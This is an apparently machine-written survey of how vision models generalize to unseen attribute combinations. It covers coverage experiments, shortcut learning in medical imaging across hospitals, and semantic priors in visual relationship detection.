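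Adding combinations worked better. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose when k increased with n fixed, and also when n increased while only one combination per value stayed unseen. The researchers saved each network at the point in training where it did best on the test set, which a developer could not do in practice. This may overstate the successes, but it makes the failures more convincing because they occurred despite this advantage.

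Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested coverage in more complicated scenes. Each rendered image showed several objects with different shapes, sizes and materials or other properties, and a model had to answer questions about them. They reserved 20% of the possible objects for testing and trained on progressively smaller selections of the rest, roughly halving the selection each time. Every training set had 40,000 images. With image features from DINOv2, a successor to DINO, the percentages of correct answers about scenes of unseen objects were:

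| | Wide coverage | Medium | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex (textured solids) | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Super-CLEVR (vehicles) | 68.1 | 63.0 | 51.7 |
| MOVi-C (scanned household objects) | 60.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 |

Accuracy on familiar objects changed in the opposite direction, as it had in Madan and colleagues' experiments. Kapl and colleagues also ran a control in which the answering model received the true properties of every object instead of an image. The model reached nearly 100% accuracy on unseen CLEVRTex objects after training with wide coverage, but did notably worse after training with narrower coverage. Some of the failure therefore comes from the part of the system that uses the features, and a better image encoder alone would not fix that part of the failure.

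### Features that add up

The data-scaling experiments also tested whether a network's features, the numbers it computes from an image, become additive (or linearly factored) as coverage increases. In additive features, the part for "red" is the same whether the object is a cube or a ball.

To measure this, the researchers averaged the features of all images with a given value, such as all red objects, to estimate its part. They then added the parts for each image and compared the sum with the image's actual features. The result is

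R² = 1 − (squared error of the sum of parts) / (squared error of the overall average).

An R² of 1 means that the parts reproduce the features exactly, and 0 means that they do no better than using the same average for every image. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on features from all combinations, including those the network had never seen, to check whether the features contained the information at all. They describe three phases:

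| Coverage | Can a simple classifier read the attributes? | Are the features additive? | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | Poorly, below 80% | No | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | Yes, about 100% | Partly | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | Yes | Mostly, R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the network has the information it needs but makes mistakes on new combinations of attributes. Retraining its last layer on every combination would correct many of these mistakes, but that would require images of the missing combinations.

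Additive features remove this need. In the grid above, the features of shape 1 in colour 3 are

(shape 1, colour 2) − (shape 2, colour 2) + (shape 2, colour 3),

and all three of these combinations are in the training set. This is the same arithmetic that reconstructs a waterbird on land, and it is why two combinations per value are enough in theory. With only one combination per value, no such chain connects the shapes to the other colours.

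The networks in the 3-by-3 test were trained on two combinations per value and still failed, because a network trained from scratch needed far more combinations to learn additive features. Long chains may also reduce accuracy. With ten shapes, ten colours and two combinations per value, some unseen combinations require a chain of nine seen ones. If the features are only roughly additive, each step can add error, and training on more combinations per value shortens the chain.

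Pretraining could supply additive features even when the new dataset covers few combinations. When the researchers estimated the parts from two combinations per value, using fixed features from CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% for some attributes. CLIP did best on colours, while DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. Neither was reliable on everything, and classifiers trained on their features still improved when training covered more combinations.

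Uselis and colleagues found that pretrained models had partly additive features, with R² values of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. When simple classifiers were trained on 10% of the combinations, models with more additive features tended to be more accurate on unseen combinations in all three datasets. This is a correlation, and the models also differed in size and training data. DINO models, which are trained without captions, fit the same pattern as CLIP, so a model does not need captions to acquire partly additive features.

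### Which combinations are missing

A test's difficulty depends on both coverage and how close the unseen combinations are to the training data. Suppose objects have a size, a shape and a colour, and small blue cubes are absent from training. If the training set has small cubes in other colours, a network can treat "small cube" as a single pattern and still succeed. If the training set has no small cubes, no small blue objects and no blue cubes, the network has to recognise each attribute separately.

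*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) expresses this difference as an index c, the smallest number of attributes that a test image may share with its closest training image. With three attributes, c = 2 allows a test on small blue cubes when small red cubes are in the training set. At c = 1, some test images share only one attribute with any training image. At c = 0, the test includes attribute values that never appeared in training. At c = 3, every combination in the test also appeared in training.

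They trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets, keeping the number of training images and the number of combinations fixed as c changed. No model succeeded at c = 0, and almost all were perfect when every combination was familiar. Between these extremes, accuracy usually rose with c. On two datasets of simple shapes, most models scored close to 100% on unseen combinations for c above 1 but performed poorly at c = 1. A model that passes a test with closely related combinations may therefore have learned pairs of attributes instead of individual ones.

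Training for up to 240 times as many steps made little difference. No ordinary architecture removed the problem, although ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, did better than most. Models pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than those trained from scratch, whereas the data-scaling experiments found an advantage for pretraining. Camposampiero and colleagues continued to train the whole pretrained network on the new images, while the data-scaling team kept the pretrained features fixed. Further training may have replaced useful features with shortcuts, but neither experiment tested this directly.

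### Building separate attributes into the network

Camposampiero and colleagues also extended the separate networks of Madan and colleagues by testing models with a complete sub-network for each attribute. These models beat ConvNeXt by an average of 21.38 percentage points on unseen combinations. Their drawback is size, since each additional attribute needs another full sub-network.

Their Attribute Invariant Networks (AINs) give each attribute its own first layer and output layer, while all attributes share the much larger middle section. To predict shape, the network passes the image through the first shape layer, the shared section and the shape output layer. To predict colour, it processes the image again, starting with the first colour layer. During training, errors in predicting colour change the colour layers and the shared section but not the first shape layer, so that layer does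 not have to preserve information that only colour prediction needs.

This is a limited form of prior knowledge. The designer specifies which attributes exist and that changing one should not change the prediction of another, but not what a shape or a colour looks like. With the same basic network in each case, Camposampiero and colleagues report these accuracies on unseen combinations, in per cent:

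| | Ordinary network | AIN | Separate sub-networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN (geometric puzzles) | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR (rendered solids) | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| Extra parameters | 0 | 6.4 to 16 | 300 to 600 |

An answer counts as correct only if every attribute is right, which makes these scores lower than an average over attributes would be. Across all six datasets, AINs gained 23.43 points over the ordinary network, with gains ranging from 10 points on Cars3D to 55 on I-RAVEN. AINs add few parameters, but they need more computation than the parameter count suggests, because the shared section processes each image once per attribute.

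Separate layers can still learn shortcuts. If colour predicts shape in the training images, the shape layer can learn to detect colour, because this reduces errors in predicting shape. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that their design encourages independence between attributes without guaranteeing it. The design mainly reduces interference between predictions, and it requires labels for every attribute the network is supposed to separate.

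Kapl and colleagues tested a different built-in assumption, that a scene consists of distinct objects. Their object-centric models compress an image into seven lists of numbers, called slots, aiming for one slot per object, whereas DINOv2 produces 256 lists for small patches of the image. With a small answering model, slots raised accuracy on unseen CLEVRTex objects by 5.6 to 12.3 points, but changed it by less than 2 points on the other two datasets. With a larger answering model, the effect ranged from −3.5 to +3.0 points, and the losses were largest when coverage was wide. The assumption helped most when the model had few other ways to learn the same structure.

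### From simple shapes to real pictures

Studies of image generators suggest that coverage also matters outside classification. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, to draw four shapes in eight colours. With the total number of images fixed, wider coverage improved the drawings of unseen combinations, and at 75% coverage a set of models trained on 10,000 images drew all of them correctly. Adding images per combination gave no consistent gain. In another test with up to 16 colours, accuracy was about 40% when each shape appeared in two colours and 100% when it appeared in six or more, so the number of combinations per value may matter more than the percentage covered. Combinations of shape and number of objects were an exception. Even at 75% coverage, only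 10.0% of drawings had the right shape and 46.4% the right number, largely because objects touched and merged. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) also found that accuracy fell as more combinations were withheld from training, most sharply for the relative positions of objects. In this study, however, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 images helped with unseen combinations. More images can therefore help once the training set covers enough combinations, although they did not make up for wide gaps.

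Real pictures are a harder test of whether these results apply more broadly. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained their own CLIP models on captioned photographs, sketches, paintings and other styles. They controlled which kinds of object appeared in each style and tested the models on sketches of objects that they had seen only in other styles. The percentages of correct answers were:

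| Training images | Accuracy on unseen sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of some possible answers | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects instead | 36.9 |
| Sketches of the tested objects included | 44.3 |

A wider range of styles helped, but adding sketches of some possible answers did not. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a new shortcut, which was to assume that a sketch always shows one of the objects it has seen sketched. By Bayes' rule, this is the correct inference from the training data, which contained no sketches of the tested objects. When the added sketches showed objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%, about 70% of the way from the photographs-only result to the upper limit. The new sketches came from a different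 collection, which could account for some of the gain. Still, the experiment shows why partial coverage can backfire, since including a style for only some of the possible answers creates another skew.

Coverage also failed to help when one style looked too different from the rest. A CLIP model trained on quick line doodles of some objects and on other styles of all objects recognised 50.7% of doodles of the objects it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of doodles of the other objects. Kempf and colleagues found that the model processed doodles differently from other pictures in its intermediate layers. What it had learned about an object from photographs and paintings therefore did little to help it recognise a doodle of that object.

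The artificial grids leave out two difficulties of natural scenes. First, natural scenes have far more possible combinations. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, most noun-adjective pairs never occur, so a developer can't expect to collect 75% of them. Second, the things being labelled often change each other's appearance. Rendering software can turn a red cube blue without altering its shape, but a person sits differently on an elephant than on a horse, and each animal hides different parts of the rider. A model that has learned to recognise people and elephants separately may therefore encounter a posture it has never seen.

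## Failures found when medical image models meet other hospitals

In medical imaging, the same failure occurs in data that nobody skewed on purpose. Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and labelling habits, so the hospital where an image was taken can become a spurious attribute, like the background in Waterbirds. Researchers check for this with external validation, testing a model on images from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Most report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

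### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to move, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labelling software also counted a Mount Sinai image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Pooling the Mount Sinai and NIH images therefore made the hospital a predictor of the pneumonia label.

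The team trained CNNs on each source and on the pool, with these AUCs on new images:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set but a much lower AUC at either hospital alone. It could raise its combined score by rating Mount Sinai patients as more likely to have pneumonia than NIH patients, because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images without pneumonia. Ranking patients using only their hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

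A separate network identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians use to mark left and right in the picture helped, but the network hardly depended on them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether pneumonia models used this information, the team drew five sets of patients, each with 10,000 from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed. Madan and colleagues' car experiments likewise varied only the joint label distribution.

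| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A stronger link between hospital and disease raised the internal score and opened a gap between it and the Indiana score, which is good evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut. It is less certain that they also became worse in Indiana, because the test set there had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. In the first table, the pooled model had the highest Indiana score. The clearest harm from pooling was that the internal score of 0.931 greatly overstated how well the model would work elsewhere.

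The problem can also occur when a model is trained at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The emergency department's images were also stored with black and white reversed, which the team noticed only when they checked the images by hand.

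### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams built training sets by taking positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reconstructed such a dataset. Its 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites, and its 112,120 negative images came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

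The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because all the images came from one region. These models also did well on new images from their own dataset and poorly on the other dataset. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals over a different period.

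Simpler networks showed the same gap, which suggests that excess complexity did not cause the drop. The disease label may also have meant something different in the Spanish data, where positives were based on laboratory tests and some of those patients may have had no visible signs in their lungs. However, the gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

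They looked for shortcuts using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, image edges and shoulders. The team then edited the images to test whether these features affected the predictions. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by nearly 280 for the positive one. Out of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect on the negative image and none did on the positive one. The markers clearly affected these predictions, but one pair of images is not enough to establish how often they decided the outcome.

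External validation can miss shortcuts that exist at both hospitals. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex at a new hospital, so if more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, relying on sex can raise a model's score on both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

Better-curated datasets may avoid some of these problems. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to detect one shortcut each. It found that sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early open dataset made by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets may still contain other shortcuts.

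### Surgical ink and chest drains

Medical care can leave marks that reveal a diagnosis. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it, which can make ink more common in pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. They photographed the same 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures.

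| | False alarms among 107 harmless moles | Melanomas found, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 17 | 22 |
| Ink | 58 | 23 |
| Ink cropped out | 3 | 23 |

Because the moles were the same, the difference between 17 and 58 false alarms must come from the ink or from small differences between photographs, and the team's heat maps also suggested that the ink was responsible. Winkler and colleagues raise the possibility that the network learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was more common in the melanoma training images. Cropped photographs also produced fewer false alarms than uncropped photographs of unmarked skin, so other things around a mole may have contributed to the false alarms, or the network may do better when the mole fills more of the picture.

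A similar problem affects the detection of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, and many archived X-rays show patients after this treatment. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. A network that relies on drains could work at every hospital, since drains are a common treatment, and still fail the patients who most need a diagnosis. As Zech and colleagues note, someone arriving at an emergency department with a collapsed lung does not yet have a drain.

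Language supervision has not removed the gap in detecting collapsed lungs between X-rays with and without chest drains. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six medical models trained on X-rays and text, using zero-shot classification. Five did better on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision measure adjusted for how common the disease was. The sixth was no better than chance at detecting collapsed lungs in another dataset, so it had little performance to lose on images without drains.

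Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features of one of these models, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap, with AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This is weak evidence that the shortcut is harmless. In the group with drains, both the healthy and the collapsed lungs had them, so a model that only detected drains could not tell the two apart. Another network also supplied the drain labels for images without a collapsed lung, and it had missed drains in three of the five images that the team inspected.

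All these comparisons are between patients with drains and different patients without them. The two groups may also differ in how visible the collapsed lung is, so the comparisons are less conclusive than those between photographs of the same mole with and without ink.

### Current models at new hospitals

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran a large test of two networks trained on NIH X-rays, a CNN and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. They used new images from NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. On the eight findings that Stanford had also labelled, the CNN's average AUC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. On the ten findings used for the Hanoi comparison, it rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The transformer's results changed by similar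 amounts.

A more serious problem, which these averages don't show, is that thresholds chosen at NIH often failed at other hospitals. A model reports a finding only when its score is above the threshold. The CNN detected 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, or one of 121 cases. For enlarged hearts, the figure fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. The AUC at Stanford was still above 0.82 for both findings, so the model ranked patients fairly well but gave most of the sick ones scores below the threshold. It detected a larger share of cases for some other findings, so accuracy did not fall uniformly.

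*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that AUC fell less than measures that depend on a threshold or on precision. In those tests, models usually kept detecting the disease but produced more false positives. The size of the drop in performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on the type of network.

DeGrave and colleagues recommended checking models with explanation methods before clinical use. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could warn of individual errors at a new hospital. They measured how strongly each map focused on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence. The detector's AUC rose by at most 0.011, and it fell for the CNN in Hanoi. Saliency maps can help researchers find possible shortcuts to test, but a plausible map is weak evidence that a particular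 diagnosis is correct.

Large pretrained models for pathology also encode which hospital an image came from, because laboratories stain and scan tissue in recognisably different ways. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) compared ten such models using a robustness index, which measures whether images with similar features in a model share a tissue or cancer type, or merely a hospital. Only one model's features reflected biology more than hospital, and only slightly. When classifiers using these features misidentified a cancer type, the cause was often similarity to images of another type from the same hospital.

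*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 models, in which robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training raised every model's average robustness score, and scores tended towards about 0.9.

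Some models do transfer well. Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a top-ranked model from the RSNA pulmonary embolism detection*, tested a model for finding blood clots in the lungs on 1,038 patients in Dresden. The model had an AUC of 0.94, although one false alarm was a chest drain mistaken for a clot. They chose the decision threshold using the Dresden data, so the result does not show that an existing threshold would have worked.

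Hahlbohm and colleagues also cite a review in which 81% of algorithms did worse on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. Published results may understate the problem, since many teams never test on external data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external validation in only 18.8% of studies, and suggests that teams with stronger methods may be more inclined to do it.

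### Why a drop does not identify its cause

External validation measures the combined effect of everything that differs between two hospitals. The test sets that Chapagai and colleagues used differed in several ways at once:

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Software reading reports | Three or five radiologists | Five radiologists |
| X-rays taken from front to back | 38% | 84% | None |
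| Median age | 48 | 62 | 52 |
| Images with edema | 2% | 17% | None |

The Stanford figures for age and direction cover only the 202 images for which these were recorded, and the Hanoi ages cover 468 of 3,000 images. As the researchers suggest, the higher AUC in Hanoi may simply be due to cleaner labels.

Edema was more common at Stanford, but that alone cannot explain the edema result, because the detection rate is calculated only from patients who have edema and does not depend on how many there are. Either the images of edema looked different, perhaps because more of them were taken from front to back, or the radiologists counted different cases as edema. The results do not show which of these was the cause.

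The *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition in chest X-ray classification, similarly cautions against attributing the gap between its internal and external test results to the hospital alone. The external test had only 79 NIH images, which the organisers had selected through reports and expert review, and its mix of diseases differed from that in the internal test.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Outlining the lungs might stop a model from using a marker in the corner of the image, but it would not remove the scanner's effect on how the lungs appear. It also would not help if two hospitals disagreed about which patients had the disease.

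## Object relationships and semantic priors tested on unseen combinations

Hospitals differ in many ways at once, so when a model performs worse at a new hospital, the joint label distribution is rarely the only possible cause. Photographs labelled with relationships between objects allow a narrower test, because researchers can list every combination of labels in the training images and score a model separately on the combinations that are missing. Several teams have used such datasets to compare models with and without a semantic prior.

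### Triples and recall@k

A relationship label is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as person–ride–horse. The predicate can be an action, a position ("under") or a comparison ("taller than"). *Visual Relationship Detection with Language Priors* (Lu, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Visual Relationship Dataset (VRD), which has 4,000 training images and 1,000 test images. It covers 100 kinds of object and 70 predicates, so 100 × 70 × 100 = 700,000 triples are possible. The images contain only 6,672 of them, and 1,877 occur in the test set but never in training. For example, elephants standing on streets appear only in the test images, although the training images include dogs standing on streets. Later researchers also used VRD to test logical rules.

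The usual score is recall@k, the percentage of labelled triples that appear among a model's k most confident predictions for an image. Lu and colleagues chose it because annotators never list every relationship in a picture. If the label is "person push bicycle", a prediction of "person next to bicycle" may well be true too. Recall@k does not count this prediction as an error, although it takes up one of the k places.

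In predicate detection, the model receives the names and positions of both objects and only has to choose the predicate. In relationship detection, it also has to find and name the objects. Most VRD results allow one predicate per pair of objects, and the images generally have fewer than 50 labelled pairs. Recall@50 and recall@100 are therefore almost identical in predicate detection, and both amount to the share of triples for which the model's first choice of predicate matches the label.

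This rule has a large effect on the scores. In *Visual Relationship Detection with Internal and External Linguistic Knowledge Distillation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2017), one model's recall@100 on unseen combinations was 19.2% with one predicate per pair and 76.4% when it could propose all 70. The VRD figures below are for predicate detection with one predicate per pair, unless otherwise noted.

### Scoring triples with word vectors

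Most triples have few or no examples, so a separate detector for each one would have little to learn from. Lu and colleagues instead trained one network to recognise objects and another to recognise predicates from the part of the image that encloses both objects. The visual score of a triple is

V = (probability of the subject) × (score of the predicate) × (probability of the object).

They multiplied V by a language score f, which does not use the image. It relies on word vectors, lists of 300 numbers learned from text, which are similar for words that occur in similar contexts. For a given predicate,

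f = w · [subject's word vector, object's word vector] + b,

where the weights w and the constant b are specific to that predicate. "Horse" and "elephant" have similar vectors, so person–ride–elephant gets a score close to that of person–ride–horse even if nobody rides an elephant in the training images.

Training combines three goals. The main one is for the correct triple's V × f to exceed that of the best wrong triple by at least 1. The frequency goal is for common triples to have higher language scores than rare ones. If triple R occurs more often in training than triple R′, the penalty is

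max(0, f(R′) − f(R) + 1),

which disappears only when f(R) is higher by at least 1. The similarity goal is for differences in language score to reflect differences in meaning, which the method checks on 500,000 random pairs of triples. The frequency goal has a weight of 0.05 and the similarity goal a weight of 0.002. To make a prediction, the model picks the triple with the highest V × f.

Lu and colleagues measured how much each part contributed:

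| Recall@100, per cent | All test triples | Unseen triples |
|---|---|---|
| Visual score only | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Language score with the frequency goal, no image | 18.2 | 5.1 |
| Both scores, with the frequency goal | 35.2 | 6.1 |
| Full model, with the similarity goal | 47.9 | 8.5 |

The language score added 41 points on all triples but only 5 on unseen ones. Most of the overall gain came with the frequency goal, which teaches the model the skew of the training set. The similarity goal is more relevant to unseen combinations, but it added only about 2 points on them.

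The visual model was also a weak baseline. Lu and colleagues kept its image features fixed when they trained the final predicate scores. Yu and colleagues trained the whole network on the same image regions, without any language information, and it reached 34.8% on all triples and 12.8% on unseen ones. Better visual training therefore improved results on unseen combinations more than the word vectors had.

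### Multiplying visual evidence by a semantic prior

Baier, Ma and Tresp (2017), in *Improving Visual Relationship Detection using Semantic Modeling of Scene Descriptions*, kept the visual networks of Lu and colleagues but replaced the language score. Write s, r and o for the subject, predicate and object, and x_s, x_r and x_o for their image regions, where x_r encloses both objects. The method assumes that the appearance of each region depends only on its own label:

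p(s,r,o,x_s,x_r,x_o) ∝ p(s,r,o) · p(x_s|s) · p(x_r|r) · p(x_o|o).

The first factor, p(s,r,o), is the semantic prior. The others are hard to estimate, since a classifier gives the probability of a label given an image, not of an image given a label. Bayes' rule converts one to the other:

p(x_s|s) = p(s|x_s) · p(x_s) / p(s).

For a given image, p(x_s) is the same for every triple, so it does not affect the ranking. Doing the same for the predicate and object gives the fusion formula

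p(s,r,o|image) ∝ p(s,r,o) · [p(s|x_s) · p(r|x_r) · p(o|x_o)] / [p(s) · p(r) · p(o)].

The division is necessary because each classifier's output already reflects how common its label was in training. Suppose a photograph shows a person and an elephant, and the predicate classifier gives odds of 8 to 1 for "on" over "ride". If "on" was ten times as common as "ride" in training, the division leaves odds of 10 to 8 for "ride" from the image alone. If the semantic prior gives "ride" three times the probability of "on" for a person and an elephant, the final odds are 30 to 8 for "ride". Without the division, they would be 8 to 3 for "on".

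Unlike the general correction for label frequencies, the formula can be used for combinations absent from training, because it divides only by the frequencies of single labels, which are positive as long as each label occurs somewhere in training. However, it assumes that "ride" looks the same whatever the animal, which is only roughly true of horses and elephants.

The prior must also give unseen triples a probability above zero. Baier and colleagues used link prediction, a family of methods for guessing missing facts in a database. Each object type and predicate gets a short list of numbers, and the method combines three lists into a score θ for the triple. The simplest version, DistMult, multiplies the three lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The prior is proportional to exp(θ), and training chooses the lists that minimise

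the sum over all triples of [exp(θ) − n · θ],

where n is the number of times the triple occurs in the training set. For a single triple, this is lowest when exp(θ) equals n. But the lists are too short to reproduce every count, so similar objects end up with similar lists. A motorcycle and a bicycle both have wheels and handlebars, for instance, so if many people ride motorcycles in the training data, person–ride–bicycle also gets a high score. Longer lists eventually lowered recall on unseen triples, because they let the model fit the training counts too closely.

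| Recall@100, per cent | All test triples | Unseen triples |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (Lu and colleagues) | 47.9 | 8.5 |
| DistMult prior | 42.2 | 12.4 |
| RESCAL prior | 52.7 | 16.3 |
| ComplEx prior | 53.1 | 15.7 |
| Multiway neural network prior | 51.8 | 16.6 |
| No separate prior | 47.9 | 14.3 |

A different prior gives the best result in each of the two columns. DistMult probably did worse because it gives the same score when subject and object are swapped, so it rates horse–ride–person as plausible as person–ride–horse.

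The last row comes from a follow-up paper, *Improving Information Extraction from Images with Learned Semantic Models* (Baier, Ma and Tresp, 2018). It is a control in which a single network predicts the predicate directly from the image region and learned vectors for the subject and object. The control reached 14.3% on unseen triples, so about 6 of the 8 points gained over the word-vector model did not require a separate prior. Because the control still learns which predicates tend to go with which objects, it shows that the separate prior added little, but not how a model would do without such information.

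The semantic prior also contains no knowledge from outside the dataset, since Baier and colleagues fitted it to the training triples alone. Its success shows that the training labels contain more information about unseen combinations than the earlier model had used. The word vectors came from outside text, but the model that used them did worse on unseen triples. This doesn't prove that word vectors are less useful than the training triples, because the two models also differ in how they combine language with vision.

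All these models were given the correct object names. In relationship detection, where they had to find the objects themselves, recall@100 on unseen triples was 0.8% with vision only, 3.5% with word vectors and 6.2% with the best semantic prior.

### Adding knowledge from Wikipedia

Yu and colleagues compared knowledge from inside and outside the dataset more directly. They estimated how often each predicate occurs with a given subject and object, first from the training labels and then from a copy of Wikipedia with about 4 billion words. For the Wikipedia counts, they used a program that extracts subject-predicate-object triples from sentences.

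They used these frequencies to train a network, the student, which received the image region, the objects' positions and their word vectors. A second set of predictions, the teacher's, came from multiplying the student's probabilities by the frequencies from text or labels. The student learned to match both the correct labels and the teacher's predictions, with equal weight on each. At test time, either set of predictions can serve as the final answer:

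| Recall@100, per cent | Student, all | Student, unseen | Teacher, all | Teacher, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added frequencies | 41.3 | 14.1 | – | – |
| Training labels | 47.5 | 17.0 | 54.1 | 8.8 |
| Wikipedia | 36.1 | 11.8 | 30.4 | 11.1 |
| Training labels and Wikipedia | 48.9 | 19.2 | 54.1 | 9.7 |

Adding triple frequencies from Wikipedia to those from the training labels raised the student's recall on unseen triples from 17.0% to 19.2%. This is direct evidence that outside knowledge can help, but the gain is small. With Wikipedia frequencies alone, the student did worse than with no added frequencies. Yu and colleagues attribute this to noise, partly from errors in extracting the triples. Reporting bias may also contribute, since encyclopedia writers have little reason to mention that a plate is on a table.

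How a model used the prior mattered more than where the prior came from. When the prior came from training-label frequencies, switching from the student to the teacher raised overall recall by about 7 points but cut recall on unseen triples by about half. The teacher multiplies the student's probabilities by these frequencies, which pushes unseen triples down the ranking because they have little or no support in the training labels. The student's probabilities already reflect the training skew, because its inputs include the objects' word vectors, so the multiplication counts the skew twice. Unlike the fusion formula, it has no division to correct for this. The student uses the prior only as a guide during training and can depart from it when the image suggests something else.

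Yu and colleagues also added training images from Visual Genome, a much larger dataset. Recall for the student without added frequencies rose by less than one point, both on all triples and on unseen ones.

### Why ordinary tests reward a skewed prior

Predictions based only on training-label frequencies, without the image, scored 51.3% on all VRD test triples, close to the 53.1% for the best semantic prior combined with vision. On unseen triples, the frequency-based predictions scored only 3.7%.

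The same problem affects scene graph generation, the task of finding all the objects in an image and the relationships between them. Most studies use a version of Visual Genome with 150 kinds of object and 50 predicates. Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017) found in *Neural Motifs* that the most frequent predicate for a given pair of object types was correct 70% of the time, and that one of the five most frequent was correct 97% of the time.

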